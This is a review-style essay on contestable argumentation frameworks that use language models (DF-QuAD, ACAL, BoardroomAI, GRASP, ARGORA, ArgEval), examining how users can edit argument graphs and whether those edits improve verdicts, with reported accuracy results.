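Qnt-Arg scores highest on debates but almost nine points below an ordinary language model on CONFACT, a set built around conflicting evidence. On the last two sets, neither graph method in the table beats a decision model that uses no graph. Qlt-Arg can do slightly better than the decision model on AVeriTeC, with 80.5%, if the system uses it only when grounded semantics rejects at least one passage. In all other cases, the language model answers from the passages. Grounded semantics accepted every passage in 82% of AVeriTeC cases, and the graph then did not help the language model choose between the passages.

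Qlt-Arg handled conflicting evidence best, but its answers are harder to contest. A language model makes the final decision, so neither of Freedman and colleagues' guarantees applies. A user who lowers the credibility score of the headline about the pepper can predict how the set of accepted passages will change, but not how the model will respond to that change. The correction may therefore have no effect on the answer, or the wrong effect.

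### Right and wrong corrections

Even where the guarantees apply, they do not ensure that an edit is justified. Suppose the claim in Freedman and colleagues' example had been false and the attacking argument sound. A user who mistook that argument for a fallacy and cut its score from 0.9 to 0.5 would still have raised the claim's score from 0.4 to 0.6, replacing a right verdict with a wrong one, because DF-QuAD responds to an edit in the same way whether or not the user is mistaken.

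The more accurate the system is, the better a user must be at telling wrong verdicts from right ones to improve its results. The best ArgLLM with GPT-4o was right on 83 of every 100 medical claims. If a user overturns half of the 17 wrong verdicts, she corrects 8.5 on average. If she also overturns one in ten of the right ones, she spoils 8.3, which cancels nearly all of the gain. To improve the results, she must be about five times as likely to overturn a wrong verdict as a right one. At 95% accuracy, this ratio rises to 19 to 1.

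Freedman and colleagues have in mind domain experts who could use their own knowledge to revise scores and add arguments. A doctor may well meet the standard for claims in her specialty, but they do not test this. In the earlier version, they also warn that "bad actors" could use contestation to subvert the reasoning, so they intend the method for trusted human oversight. Zhou and colleagues raise the same concern about whoever runs the system, who could choose a scoring method that favours a particular agenda and present the result as a fair calculation. They ask anyone presenting such results to disclose how the scores came about.

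A change of score is particularly hard for others to check because the user doesn't have to give a reason. The user in the example had a reason, the fallacy, but the calculation used only the number 0.5. She could instead have added the fallacy to the graph as an argument attacking the attacker. With a base score of 0.44, this argument would have reduced the attacker's strength from 0.9 to about 0.5 and produced the same verdict. The next reader could then see her objection and dispute it.

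## Contesting a single attack or support link

A council member may believe that an inspection rated the bridge sound (B) and that it skipped the cables (C), yet deny that C defeats B. Perhaps she knows that another team inspected the cables the same week. Lowering C's base score would record the wrong objection, because C is true and she disputes the link between the two arguments.

In a graph with plain attacks, a person can only keep or delete a link. An *edge-weighted graph* gives every attack and support its own number from 0 to 1, so a person can also state that an argument bears on its target only a little. To handle these weights, DF-QuAD need only multiply the strength of each attacker and supporter by the weight of its link before pooling them. A link with weight 1 works as before, and a link with weight 0 has no effect. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka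 and colleagues, 2025) describes a base score as prior belief in an argument and a weight as the argument's relevance to the discussion.

Let w be the weight of C's attack on B, and leave all other links at 1. B's strength is then 0.8 − 0.72w, and the pooled attack on A from B and D is 0.86 − 0.504w. Since F still supports A with 0.7, the strength of the claim is

A = 0.42 + 0.252w

With w = 1, this gives the original 0.672, and deleting the link gives 0.42. The verdict flips when w falls below about 0.317, so the council member can overturn it without denying the link completely. But she has no scale for choosing between a weight of 0.3, which would overturn the verdict, and one of 0.4, which would not.

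Halving the weight has the same effect on A as halving C's score, because C has only one link. If C also supported a second claim, for instance that the city should order a new inspection, lowering C's score would weaken that claim too, but lowering the weight of C's attack on B would not.

### Finding weights for a chosen result

Yin and colleagues study what they call the *contestability problem* for graphs without loops. The user names a claim and the strength it should have, and the task is to find link weights that produce this strength. The arguments, their base scores and the type of each link stay fixed.

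Changing the link weights can move the claim's strength only within a certain range. The claim is strongest when every support has weight 1 and every attack has weight 0. It is weakest when the attacks on it have weight 1, its own supports have weight 0, and its attackers are as strong as possible, which happens when supports elsewhere in the graph have weight 1 and attacks elsewhere have weight 0. Yin and colleagues prove that for DF-QuAD and the other semantics they use, the claim can reach any strength between these two extremes. For the bridge, the range runs from 0.04 to 0.85.

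In their own example, the desired rating lies outside the range. A film has a rating of 0.827, and a user would prefer 0.3. Removing the support from the film's acting lowers the rating only to 0.802. Judging by the published strengths, also removing the other support and giving the one attack full weight would still leave the rating at about 0.78, because the film starts with a high base score. To get 0.3, the user would have to contest the base score.

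To guide the search, Yin and colleagues define a *gradient-based relation attribution* for each link, which measures how sensitive the claim's strength is to the link's weight. If raising the weight by a small amount ε changes the claim's strength by Δ, the attribution is the limit of Δ/ε as ε approaches zero. For C's attack on B, it is 0.252, the slope in the formula above. A positive attribution means that adding weight to the link strengthens the claim. If the link has only one path to the claim, the number of attacks on that path, counting the link itself, determines the sign, as with the guarantees for base scores.

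The algorithm uses the attributions as follows:

1. Compute the claim's current strength and stop if it is within 0.01 of the desired one.
2. Add 0.00001 to each link's weight in turn, recompute the claim and divide the change by 0.00001 to estimate the attribution. Then restore the weight.
3. Multiply each attribution by a step size. Add the result to the link's weight if the claim is too weak, or subtract it if the claim is too strong.
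4. Set any weight that has left the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest limit, and start again.

The search takes larger steps when the claim is far from its target. If it has not succeeded after 1,000 rounds, it starts again from different weights.

Suppose an opponent of the new bridge asks for a strength of 0.47, just below the threshold, and the step size is 1. A single round is enough, and brings A to 0.471:

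| Link | Attribution | Weight after one round |
|---|---|---|
| F supports A | +0.350 | 0.650 |
| C attacks B | +0.252 | 0.748 |
| E attacks D | +0.138 | 0.862 |
| B attacks A | −0.028 | 1 |
| D attacks A | −0.138 | 1 |

The attributions equal the changes in A's strength from removing whole arguments, given in the discussion of quantitative dispute trees. They match because each argument other than A has one outgoing link, and A's strength changes linearly with any one weight. Under the quadratic energy semantics, the two measures would differ.

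The new weights don't match the council member's objection well. She disputed only C's attack on B, and setting that attack's weight to about 0.198 would have produced 0.47 by itself. The algorithm instead changed the weights of three links and reduced F's support the most, although nobody had questioned whether snapped cables are a reason to replace a bridge.

Yin and colleagues tested the algorithm on two sets of random graphs. The first set had 100 graphs of each size and resembled recommender systems, with 10 to 100 arguments and about as many links per graph. They ran the algorithm under three semantics, and the target was always the midpoint of the attainable range. The algorithm reached the target every time in at most four attempts, with average run times below 1.5 seconds and median times of about 0.1 seconds or less. The second set resembled the layers of small neural networks,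 with up to 65 arguments and 904 links. The algorithm again reached the target every time, though the slowest configuration took 12.5 seconds on average.

The first set of graphs was easier than it looks. Given how Yin and colleagues generated the links, about 13% of the graphs would have had nothing attacking or supporting the claim, so the algorithm had nothing to do. Still, the results leave little doubt that the search works. Random graphs cannot show whether the new weights are better than the old ones, because there is no fact about how relevant one random argument is to another. Yin and colleagues leave studies with users to future work.

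### The objection that any verdict is available

In the film example, the user decides how much acting matters, so if she doesn't care about it, the system should lower its weight. In the bridge example, whether C undermines B depends on what the inspectors did, not on the user's preferences. Yet the algorithm treats the two cases alike. An opponent of the bridge can ask for 0.47 and a supporter for 0.8, and each receives a set of weights that produces the requested verdict from the same arguments. Leofante and colleagues wanted objectors to give grounds, but the contestability problem includes no way to state them.

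This objection is serious, but it counts against only one use of the algorithm. An honest sceptic can use the same output to test how robust the verdict is. If A loses only when C's attack has less than a third of its original weight, she knows how much she would have to show about the cables. And in a graph with five links, a cheater can find suitable weights by trial and error, even without the algorithm. The danger comes from accepting a new verdict merely because someone entered weights that produce it.

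One safeguard is to require a reason for every edit to the argument graph. Akhtar and Freeman (2026) propose this in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* for a system in which language models argue about how to label industrial data and a human reviewer edits the graph before the label becomes final. Their design also calls for a named reviewer and keeps rejected arguments on record. In an invented example, a temperature sensor may measure either discharge air or mixed air, and the two labels are almost tied, with margins of 0.045 and 0.044. The reviewer rejects an argument against "mixed air" because it relies only on an abbreviation in the sensor's name, and that label's margin rises to 0.821. She then cites the section of the manual that gives the sensor's location, and the margin rises to 1.758.

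Anyone can look up that section and see whether she was right. Nobody could explain why C's attack should have a weight of 0.748 rather than 0.8. A rule requiring reasons would therefore at least exclude the raw output of Yin and colleagues' algorithm. But a person who only wants to win can also write a reason, or have a language model write one. Akhtar and Freeman warn that an auditable record does not make a decision correct, and they have not measured how their design affects the quality of decisions.

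Limiting the size of a change can block justified edits. Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, look for changes to base scores that put arguments in a desired order. They allow changes only to a chosen set of arguments and favour those whose total is close to the smallest possible. If the same approach is applied to the link weights of the bridge graph, the smallest change that makes A lose is to cut the weight of F's support by about 0.49. The council member who knows about the other inspection team would delete C's attack, a change of 1. A limit of 0.5 would block this justified deletion but allow the arbitrary cut to F's support. Restricting changes to certain links, such as those on which new evidence has come in, is more useful, provided that someone other than the user sets the restriction.

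A stronger safeguard is to let the other side answer. The council member would attack C's attack on B with the argument that another team inspected the cables, and supporters of the new bridge could reply that this team looked only at the north side. Her edit would then be debated like every other argument, by people with a motive to find its weaknesses. This requires another round of debate and an opponent who knows the subject. A person working alone to check an AI's verdict has no such opponent, and a language model playing that role might make the same mistake as the model that drew the link.

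### Systems in which people edit the graph

ACAL (Adaptive Collaboration of Argumentative LLMs) builds on ArgLLMs to answer legal questions and is one of the few systems that let users question links. Cao, Ho and colleagues describe it in *Adaptive Collaboration of Arena-Based Argumentative LLMs for Explainable and Contestable Legal Reasoning* (2026). The system assembles a team from ten legal roles, such as prosecutor, public defender and paralegal, all played by language models. Each member writes two to five arguments for or against the claim. A language model then scores the arguments and classifies each pair as attacking, supporting or neutral. The system omits any link for which the model's confidence is below 0.6.

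Users can accept, reject, edit or add arguments. They can also suggest a new strength for an argument, or a new link type where the graph is clearly wrong. The system applies the accepted edits, reruns the quadratic energy semantics, and logs who changed what and how the claim's score moved. Cao and colleagues do not specify who decides whether to accept a suggestion, which matters if the user has a stake in the case. Users can also state what kind of error they see, such as a misread precedent or a missing defence. The system may then ask them for material, or have its language model agents answer for the other side by revising or rebutting the arguments.

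Links between arguments in ACAL always run in both directions. If the bridge debate were a legal case, C's attack on B would come with an attack by B on C, so a favourable inspection would count against the statement that the inspection skipped the cables. A user who accepts only one direction would have to raise the other as an error in the graph.

Two further steps limit what an edit to the graph can achieve. When opposing arguments have similar scores, a language model picks the stronger one, and the system raises or lowers their base scores by up to 0.15. If the claim's final score is between 0.49 and 0.51, another model, the "Final Judge", reviews the case and makes a binding decision. If a correction moved the claim into this range, the verdict would presumably come from a model whose reasoning is not in the graph.

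The tests measured only accuracy. On questions about whether a statement is hearsay, ACAL with the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was right 74.5% of the time, the same as three language models debating without a graph. With the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACAL scored 76.7% and the debate 77.6%. Without the two extra steps, accuracy with the smaller model was 64.9%, and adding back only the step that picks winners between closely scored arguments raised it to 72.8%. Much of ACAL's accuracy therefore comes from judgements that users see only as slightly different scores. Cao and colleagues illustrate an edit in one worked case but report no test with lawyers or other users.

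Several of the same researchers adapted the method to check images and videos. *Contestable Multi-Agent Debate with Arena-based Argumentative Computation for Multimedia Verification* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that splits each case into six questions: what the material shows, where, when, who is involved, why someone posted it, and whether it is authentic. Each question has its own small graph. The one worked example tests the claim that a video shows an Indian Rafale fighter jet involved in Operation Sindoor, India's military operation of May 2025. A caption on the video supports the claim and two arguments attack it. The claim's final score is 0.18, so the system's report labels it refuted.

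Users can accept, reject, edit or add an argument, after which the system recomputes the claim scores. They cannot do any of this to a link. One argument about the date of such a video is that Pakistani newspapers had covered the crash on 16 April, weeks before the operation. A user might accept that the coverage exists but believe it concerned a different crash. She could rewrite the argument, or reject it even though its date is correct. She could also add her objection as a new argument, but the system links arguments only in obvious cases, so it might never connect her objection to the argument she disputes. Nguyen and colleagues report no test with users and no accuracy figures, only the worked example.

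BoardroomAI (Manivannan, 2026) is meant for business decisions in which people intervene while language-model specialists are still deliberating. Each item in its graph has a status, such as active, weakened, contested or stale, instead of a strength. The links have types, including *rebuttals*, which contradict a conclusion, and *undercuts*, which attack the step from a reason to a conclusion. The council member's objection is an undercut, because she denies that C is a reason to distrust B.

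Users can add, retract, replace, challenge or confirm items, change priorities, settle objections, and override the recommendation. Several of these actions have safeguards against users who only want to win. A challenge marks a claim as contested but does not delete it. An override requires a stated basis and leaves unresolved objections on record, so the person in charge can still impose a decision but cannot present it as the result of the arguments.

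After an edit, BoardroomAI updates only the items that depend on it and calls back only the specialists responsible for those items. In Manivannan's example, a company cuts the budget for a product launch from 100 million to 40 million. The plan to buy advertising loses its justification, but a plan to work with regional partners keeps its own, and the legal conclusions don't change. A claim with two independent justifications becomes weakened if it loses one and stale only if it loses both.

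Manivannan tested this updating on 600 generated graphs with 64 to 512 items. It found exactly the same affected items as a full recomputation while inspecting 14.6% of the graph on average. However, this result depends on all the links being present. When Manivannan deleted 10% of them at random, the method found only about 91% of the affected items. It found the complete set in 60% of cases, and in 24% when 30% of the links were deleted. Deleting links can only make the method miss affected items. The test did not include wrongly drawn links, which a user contesting a link is most likely to have noticed.

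In a pilot with 12 invented business cases and the model GPT-5.6 Terra, a program made the edits that a human would have made. Updating only the affected parts produced a valid new decision in six cases. In the other six, the system abstained because the specialists' updated material included too few of the unchanged constraints and criteria to support a decision. Rerunning the whole deliberation produced a valid decision every time. Manivannan plans to study whether people understand what changed and why, but no human participants have tested the system yet.

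*ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) reports a user study of a related interface, a tool for deliberating with several language-model agents. Participants said it was easy to use and helped them see other perspectives, but these opinions don't show whether they noticed any wrong links.

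## ARGORA and GRASP: explaining verdicts on debates between language models

The simplest way to judge a debate with AI is to ask one language model to name the winner. A person who doubts the answer then has no graph to edit or recompute. She can ask a second model, but it may well give a different answer, and she still won't know which part of the debate led to the difference.

### How much overall judgements differ

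*GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) measured this disagreement by having six language models act as judges and rank the arguments in 300 debates from strongest to weakest. Each debate had 20 or 40 arguments, written by other language models. When the judges ranked the arguments directly from the text, two judges disagreed on the order of about a third of argument pairs on average, compared with half for random rankings.

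In a debate about requiring warrants for police searches, one argument was that warrants give independent officials a say in who gets searched. Five of the judges ranked it 5th, 7th, 17th, 19th and 20th out of 20.

Clearer instructions did not solve the problem. Misra and colleagues told the judges to rank an argument highly if other arguments answered its attackers, and to ignore style and persuasiveness. Disagreement fell slightly, to 30% of pairs, in debates whose arguments the models had written independently, but rose to 47%, close to random, in ten-turn debates that a model had conducted with itself.

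These judges ranked arguments and did not name winners, and two judges with quite different rankings could still pick the same side. But other work also finds that the choice of judge matters. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that scores can change when only the judge changes, and that stronger judges are less biased by an answer's position and length, but still biased. Asking the same judge repeatedly added little when its errors were correlated. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), a strong model judge improved the results of debates between weaker models, but the benefit shrank on legal and multi-step questions and with stronger debaters.

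### A fixed rule for ranking arguments

With GRASP, Misra and colleagues' alternative, a language model never ranks the whole debate. It only scores, from 0 to 1, how strongly one argument attacks another, and does this for every pair in both directions. A fixed rule then computes the ranking:

strength = (1 + 0.6 × defence) / (1 + attack)

Here *attack* is the sum of the attackers' strengths, each multiplied by its attack score. *Defence* is the corresponding sum for arguments that attack those attackers. Every argument starts with a strength of 1, and the program repeats the calculation until the strengths stop changing.

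On the bridge graph, with every attack scored 1, C and E keep a strength of 1 because nothing attacks them. B and D each fall to 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. The claim A has two defenders of strength 1 and two attackers of strength 0.5, so it gets (1 + 0.6 × 2) / (1 + 1) = 1.1 and ranks above the unattacked C and E. The rule counts a defence twice, once when it weakens the attacker and again as a bonus. The snapped cables (F) don't affect the scores because Misra and colleagues used only attacks. There are also no base scores, so a rumour and an inspection log start with equal strength.

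With this rule, two judges disagreed on about 19% of pairs instead of a third. Five judges ranked the argument about warrants first and the sixth ranked it second. Since every judge uses the same rule, any remaining disagreement comes from the attack scores, which a reader can inspect.

It is less clear whether the rankings are good. They have a correlation of about −0.96 with the total attack on each argument, so sorting arguments from least to most attacked would give nearly the same order. Defence mattered more on small artificial graphs, where GRASP broke 0.3% of the ranking conditions that Misra and colleagues had set, compared with 22.8% for a rule based on total attack. In the graphs that language models produced, many arguments attack many others, so defence probably does less to distinguish between them.

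An argument can also go unattacked because it doesn't address the main dispute. In a debate on giving young people's votes more weight, one argument was that secure blockchain platforms could handle the different weights without tampering. Four judges' scores put it first out of 40, another judge's put it second and another's put it third. The argument shows at most that such a system could work, not that young people should have more say. When the same judges ranked the text directly, they placed it between 17th and 39th, which seems more sensible.

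Misra and colleagues do not present GRASP as a measure of truth or persuasiveness, and they recommend combining it with fact-checking, expert knowledge and human review. They tested it on 5,717 online debates in which people had voted for the more convincing side, and it picked the winner 49.3% of the time. Always picking the side against the motion would have done better, since that side won 59% of the debates in the full collection of 6,967. The attack scores in this test came from an older language model that detects contradictions, which may partly explain the low accuracy.

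Agreement between judges is a poor substitute for such checks. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) reports that leading models often agree strongly when they evaluate debates, partly because they belong to the same model family. Accuracy estimates based on this agreement did not reliably match the official results.

### Whether a model applies the rule by itself

If a language model reading a debate already weighed the arguments as a formal semantics does, the graph would do little more than display the model's reasoning. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues tested this in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) with QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD. They used argument graphs of 19 debates from an online encyclopedia and of the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*. They removed all the links, presented the arguments as a numbered dialogue, and asked four models to rank them. They compared each ranking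 with the one QuAD computed from the full graph, using a correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Instructions to the model | Encyclopedia debates | *Twelve Angry Men* |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the arguments | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| The same, with three worked rankings | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Work out the links first, then rank | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Work out the links first, with three worked analyses | 0.46 | 0.35 |

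With plain instructions, the models' rankings barely correlated with QuAD's. Asking the models to work out the links and giving them examples both helped, but the best average correlation was still only moderate. The models also did better on short debates. With plain instructions, the correlation was 0.25 for the act with 11 arguments, 0.10 for the act with 39, and −0.02 for the act with 33.

Llama 3 70B's results also depended on the order of the arguments. Sanayei and colleagues shuffled the debates for this one model, using only orders that the links between arguments allow. Shuffling did not change the graph or QuAD's ranking, but with the best instructions, the model's correlation with that ranking fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on the encyclopedia debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. The model apparently relied in part on who seemed to be answering whom.

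The models date from 2024, and current ones may do much better. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a model judged badly, because QuAD gave every argument a starting score of 0.5, while the models could give silly arguments less weight. But the results do rule out treating a formal graph as a description of how these models reached their own verdicts, so for the graph to explain the verdict, the verdict has to be computed from it.

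### How ARGORA builds its graphs

Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARGORA*, present a system that does compute its verdict from graphs, and then identifies the arguments on which the verdict depends. Several language models act as experts, and another, the orchestrator, runs the debate. It turns the user's topic into a definite task and gives each expert a field and a prompt. The debate then has four stages:

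1. Each expert answers the question without seeing the others' answers. Each distinct answer becomes the root of its own tree.
2. All experts state whether they agree with each answer and give reasons. The reasons become supporting or attacking arguments.
3. Experts review the reasons that others gave and support or attack them.
4. The author of an attacked reason may attack the criticism in return.

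The orchestrator scores every argument for relevance, evidence and logic, and the average of the three is the argument's base score. DF-QuAD then computes the strength of each answer, and the strongest wins. The winner doesn't have to reach 0.5, so an answer can win with 0.4 if its rivals are weaker.

Jin and colleagues also discard arguments whose wording is too similar to that of others, because repetition would push strengths towards 0 or 1. The filter compares sentences by similarity, so it might drop a direct denial that an opponent would want on record. For example, "the inspection did not skip the cables" is worded much like "the inspection skipped the cables".

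### Removing one link at a time

To explain a verdict, Jin and colleagues read each tree as a *causal model*, a set of equations that state what determines each quantity. The equations come from DF-QuAD, and the base scores are external inputs. Removing a link deletes one input from one equation and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. An argument's *impact* is the strength of the root answer with that argument's link in place minus its strength with the link removed.

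The model is causal only about the calculation, not about how a language model came to write or score the arguments.

For the bridge, the impacts of F, C and E match the contributions found earlier by removing whole arguments. The table sets them beside the verdicts, with 0.5 as the threshold for DF-QuAD:

| Link removed | Impact | Strength of A afterwards | Verdict under DF-QuAD | Verdict under grounded semantics |
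|---|---|---|---|---|
| F supports A | 0.350 | 0.322 | A loses | A accepted |
| C attacks B | 0.252 | 0.420 | A loses | A rejected |
| E attacks D | 0.138 | 0.534 | A wins | A rejected |

Under DF-QuAD, the first two removals flip the verdict and the third does not. If the money is not earmarked, A loses some strength, but the argument about the snapped cables still gives it enough support to stand. Under grounded semantics, removing E's attack is enough to defeat A.

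For each winning answer, ARGORA reports the argument with the largest impact, the argument with the largest impact among those directly linked to the answer, and the *most decisive chain*. This chain is the path to the root from the outermost argument with the largest impact. In the bridge graph, the outermost arguments are C, E and F. F has the largest impact of any argument and links directly to A, so it is the first two results, and the most decisive chain is the single link from F to A. Breaking the chain from C through B would also reverse the verdict, so someone checking the decision needs to know about both chains.

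For this purpose, ARGORA also lists every removal that would change the winner on its own. This list depends partly on the strength of the competing answers. Suppose another expert proposes replacing only the cables, and this answer ends with a strength of 0.6. Removing E's attack now leaves A at 0.534, behind its rival, so E has become decisive although nothing in A's own tree has changed. The list can also include links in the rival's tree, such as an attack that lowered the rival's strength.

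A verdict can be poorly supported even when the list is empty, because removing one argument may have little effect while another remains. Suppose a second argument, that the cables are past their rated life, also supports A and has a strength of 0.7, like F. A's strength then rises to 0.777. Removing either support lowers it by only 0.105, to 0.672, but removing both lowers it by 0.455, to 0.322. ARGORA would still identify the chain from C as the most decisive, with an impact of 0.252. If both supports came from the same unreliable engineer, a reader who looked only at single removals would not see how much A depended on him. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that impacts cannot simply be added together, and they plan to study removals of more than one link.

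They also separate the debate's effect on an answer's score from its base score, which is more informative than a ranking alone. In their example, the winner starts at 0.55 and ends at 0.71, while its closest rival starts at 0.72 and ends at 0.69. The arguments overcame a deficit of 0.17, but the final lead is only 0.02, and the system labels the victory fragile.

### Accuracy, and how much the graph contributes

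Jin and colleagues tested ARGORA on 2,454 questions from seven sets, with three experts and the small model GPT-4o-mini. They compared it with a single answer from the same model and with the majority of three answers to a prompt like the one ARGORA's experts receive. The last column of the table compares ARGORA's winner with the answer that had the highest base score, which isolates the effect of the arguments.

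| Questions | Single answer | Majority of three | ARGORA | Errors corrected / introduced by the arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 60.4% | 61.8% | 63.8% | 20 / 11 |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 79.6% | 81.2% | 81.2% | 14 / 5 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 79.2% | 82.4% | 88.2% | 8 / 4 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 39.4% | 45.9% | 45.0% | 12 / 10 |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 61.2% | 63.2% | 66.4% | 14 / 7 |
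| Tracking objects (MuSR) | 52.3% | 51.1% | 52.3% | 7 / 11 |
| Assigning people to teams (MuSR) | 53.6% | 53.2% | 56.4% | 9 / 8 |

In all, the arguments corrected 84 errors and introduced 56, a small net gain of 28 answers, or about one in 88 questions. On common misconceptions, where ARGORA looks best, choosing the answer with the highest base score would have been right 87.4% of the time, so most of the advantage over the majority vote was already present in the base scores. In the murder mysteries, however, the arguments account for nearly all of the gain.

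The comparison somewhat favours ARGORA, because its experts also write reasons, reviews and rebuttals, and the orchestrator scores all of them, whereas the majority vote is based on little more than three answers.

With the stronger GPT-5-mini and five experts, on five of the sets, the arguments corrected 75 errors and introduced 52. They corrected 17 errors and introduced 3 when assigning people to teams, but on graduate science they corrected only 9 and introduced 14. The choice of semantics also matters, though nobody could have known in advance which one to choose. With GPT-4o-mini on the same science questions, the quadratic energy semantics corrected 15 errors and introduced 6, while DF-QuAD corrected 12 and introduced 10 using the same graphs.

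Jin and colleagues add one case in which the reasons for the verdict matter. They wrote a fake report of a ransomware attack with planted inconsistencies, such as a criminal website whose address contained the victim's name. ARGORA, using three small models as experts, judged the report fabricated and identified the inconsistencies. Two larger models and a single copy of the small model judged it genuine. This is a nice demonstration, but it included no genuine report for comparison, so we can't tell whether the experts would have found something suspicious in that too.

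### When an outside judge changes the graph

After an ARGORA debate, the orchestrator also acts as judge. It reads the competing answers and a compressed transcript, but not the graph or its scores, and states its confidence in each answer. If the judge's choice differs from the graph's result, the system may change the graph so that the judge's choice wins. Jin and colleagues call this an *override*.

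The system tries removing each link and keeps the removals that make the judge's choice the winner. It continues only if the judge's score for its choice is at least as high as the graph's score for its own winner, after both sets of scores are scaled to sum to 1. Among the removals it kept, it looks for one that brings the graph's scores close to the judge's while changing the strengths in the graph as little as possible. If leaving the graph unchanged does better on this measure, there is no override.

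Suppose that the graph gives a score of 0.672 to replacing the bridge and 0.6 to replacing only the cables, and that there are no further arguments about replacing only the cables. Scaled to add up to 100%, the scores are 53% and 47%. The judge gives them 35% and 65%. Removing F's support, C's attack or E's attack would be enough to make replacing only the cables win. With the settings Jin and colleagues used, the system removes F's support, because the scores then become almost exactly 35% and 65%, and only A's strength changes.

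The judge never received the link from F, so it cannot have rejected that link. As in the search for link weights, the system changed the link only because of the result the change would produce.

The edited graph explains the verdict only in the narrow sense that running DF-QuAD on it gives the new winner. It is misleading about why the system chose that winner, because the system removed the link to match the judge's preference, and the graph doesn't show the grounds for that preference. A faithful explanation would have to include the original graph, the judge's scores and the removal. ARGORA's automatic report contains all three, so a patient reader can reconstruct what happened. Jin and colleagues themselves warn that matching an outside judgement may damage the structure that makes the system interpretable.

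The override is harder to defend because it barely changed the accuracy of the verdicts. With GPT-4o-mini, it gained two right answers on the medical questions and one on graduate science, and lost one on general knowledge, for a net gain of two in 2,454. With GPT-5-mini, it had a net loss of one in 1,454. One likely reason is that the judge is the same model that set the base scores. It reads a summary of the same debate, so it may well repeat its own mistakes.

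Han and colleagues also included a model's overall opinion in the calculation, but as the base score of the claim. A reader can at least see and change that number, whereas a missing link looks like a finding about the arguments.

The disagreement between the judge and the graph could be more useful than the override. With GPT-4o-mini, they gave different answers to 136 of the 2,454 questions, about one in 18. In these cases, a system could leave the graph intact, show both verdicts, and pass the question to a person. The removal that would reconcile the verdicts could then suggest what that person should check. In the bridge debate, the council would learn that the decision depends heavily on the snapped cables, and could send someone to assess the damage.

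We don't yet know whether people would use the hint well. Jin and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether their explanations improve users' understanding or trust, and Misra and colleagues also plan studies with people. A test of ARGORA would need to include some overridden verdicts, to see whether readers realize that a link is missing because of the judge or invent reasons why snapped cables don't count.

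## ArgEval: corrections that carry over to later cases

Every correction described so far affects only one graph. If a council member deletes C's attack on B and the council debates a different bridge next month, the language model will build a new graph and may repeat the mistake. ArgEval, which Adam Dejl, Matthew Williams and Francesca Toni presented at the KR conference in July 2026, reuses one set of arguments for every case, so a correction can carry over to later cases. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* applies it to choosing treatments for brain tumours. The approach requires decisions that recur with the same options, so it would suit a council that assesses fifty bridges a year better than one that debates a single bridge.

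### One graph for many cases

ArgEval starts from policy documents, such as clinical guidelines. A language model reads them section by section and lists the options they mention. For each option, the model writes and scores arguments for and against recommending it. It also gives every argument a *condition* stating which cases the argument applies to, and turns the condition into a form a program can check. The result is a general argument graph for each option, plus a shared list describing the facts that the conditions refer to, such as the patient's age.

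When a case comes in, a language model fills in the facts from its description. A program then removes every argument whose condition the case does not meet, together with any arguments beneath it. DF-QuAD computes the option's strength from the remaining arguments.

The paper's example is an 85-year-old man with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. His Karnofsky score, which rates how well a patient copes with daily life, is 90 out of 100. The claim that surgery is a suitable treatment starts at 0.5, and its general graph has four arguments:

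| Argument about surgery | Link and base score | Condition | Applies to him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete removal goes with longer survival than partial removal or biopsy | supports, 0.8 | grade 4 tumour, safe removal possible, Karnofsky score 70–100 | no |
| Surgery is the standard first treatment | supports, 0.8 | grade 4 tumour, safe removal possible | no |
| Where the tumour's location makes surgery unsafe, doctors should do a biopsy instead | attacks, 0.88 | critical brain structure involved, or Karnofsky score below 50 | yes |
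| In older patients, trials found no survival advantage over biopsy | attacks, 0.7 | grade 4 tumour, age 65 or over | yes |

Neither supporting argument applies because surgeons cannot safely remove the tumour. The attacking arguments have a pooled strength of 0.964, so surgery's final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.964 = 0.018. For a 50-year-old with the same Karnofsky score and a tumour that surgeons can safely remove, only the two supporting arguments apply, and surgery's final strength is 0.98.

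A doctor who disagrees with a recommendation can correct a fact about the current patient, which affects nobody else. She can also change the general graph or the description of a fact, which affects every later patient to whom the change applies.

Dejl, Williams and Toni distinguish *local contestability*, which covers a single case and which ArgLLMs also offer, from *global contestability*. They call a method globally contestable if its mechanism is faithfully interpretable and contesting part of that mechanism over one case can produce an updated version that performs better, by a measure chosen in advance, on other cases from the same distribution. Because the definition says only "can", one helpful correction satisfies it, even if most other corrections would make the system worse.

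This definition concerns future cases, whereas people usually contest a decision that has already gone against them. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving these people information they can use to demand that a decision-maker revoke the decision. A hospital has good reason to care about its future patients, but improving the system for them does not by itself remedy the decision already made about the first patient.

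### The brain-tumour test

The researchers tested ArgEval on invented patients. With an oncologist's advice, they chose four properties that affect treatment: age, Karnofsky score, tumour location, and methylation of the MGMT gene. They added sex, which should make no difference. Combining all the values gave 360 patients, and a language model wrote a short description of each.

A language model extracted 179 treatments from four clinical guidelines. The researchers kept nine, leaving out combinations and any treatment that fewer than three of the guidelines mentioned. With the oncologist's input and review, they then wrote rules to label each treatment for each patient as "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended". The rules produced 3,240 labels.

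A score matched the label "recommended" if it was between 0.5 and 1, "maybe recommended" between 0.25 and 0.75, and "not recommended" between 0 and 0.5. The overlap reflects uncertainty in medicine, but it makes the measure lenient. If the end points count, a system that gave every treatment exactly 0.5 would match every label. A second measure was therefore used to check how well the scores ranked the treatments for each patient.

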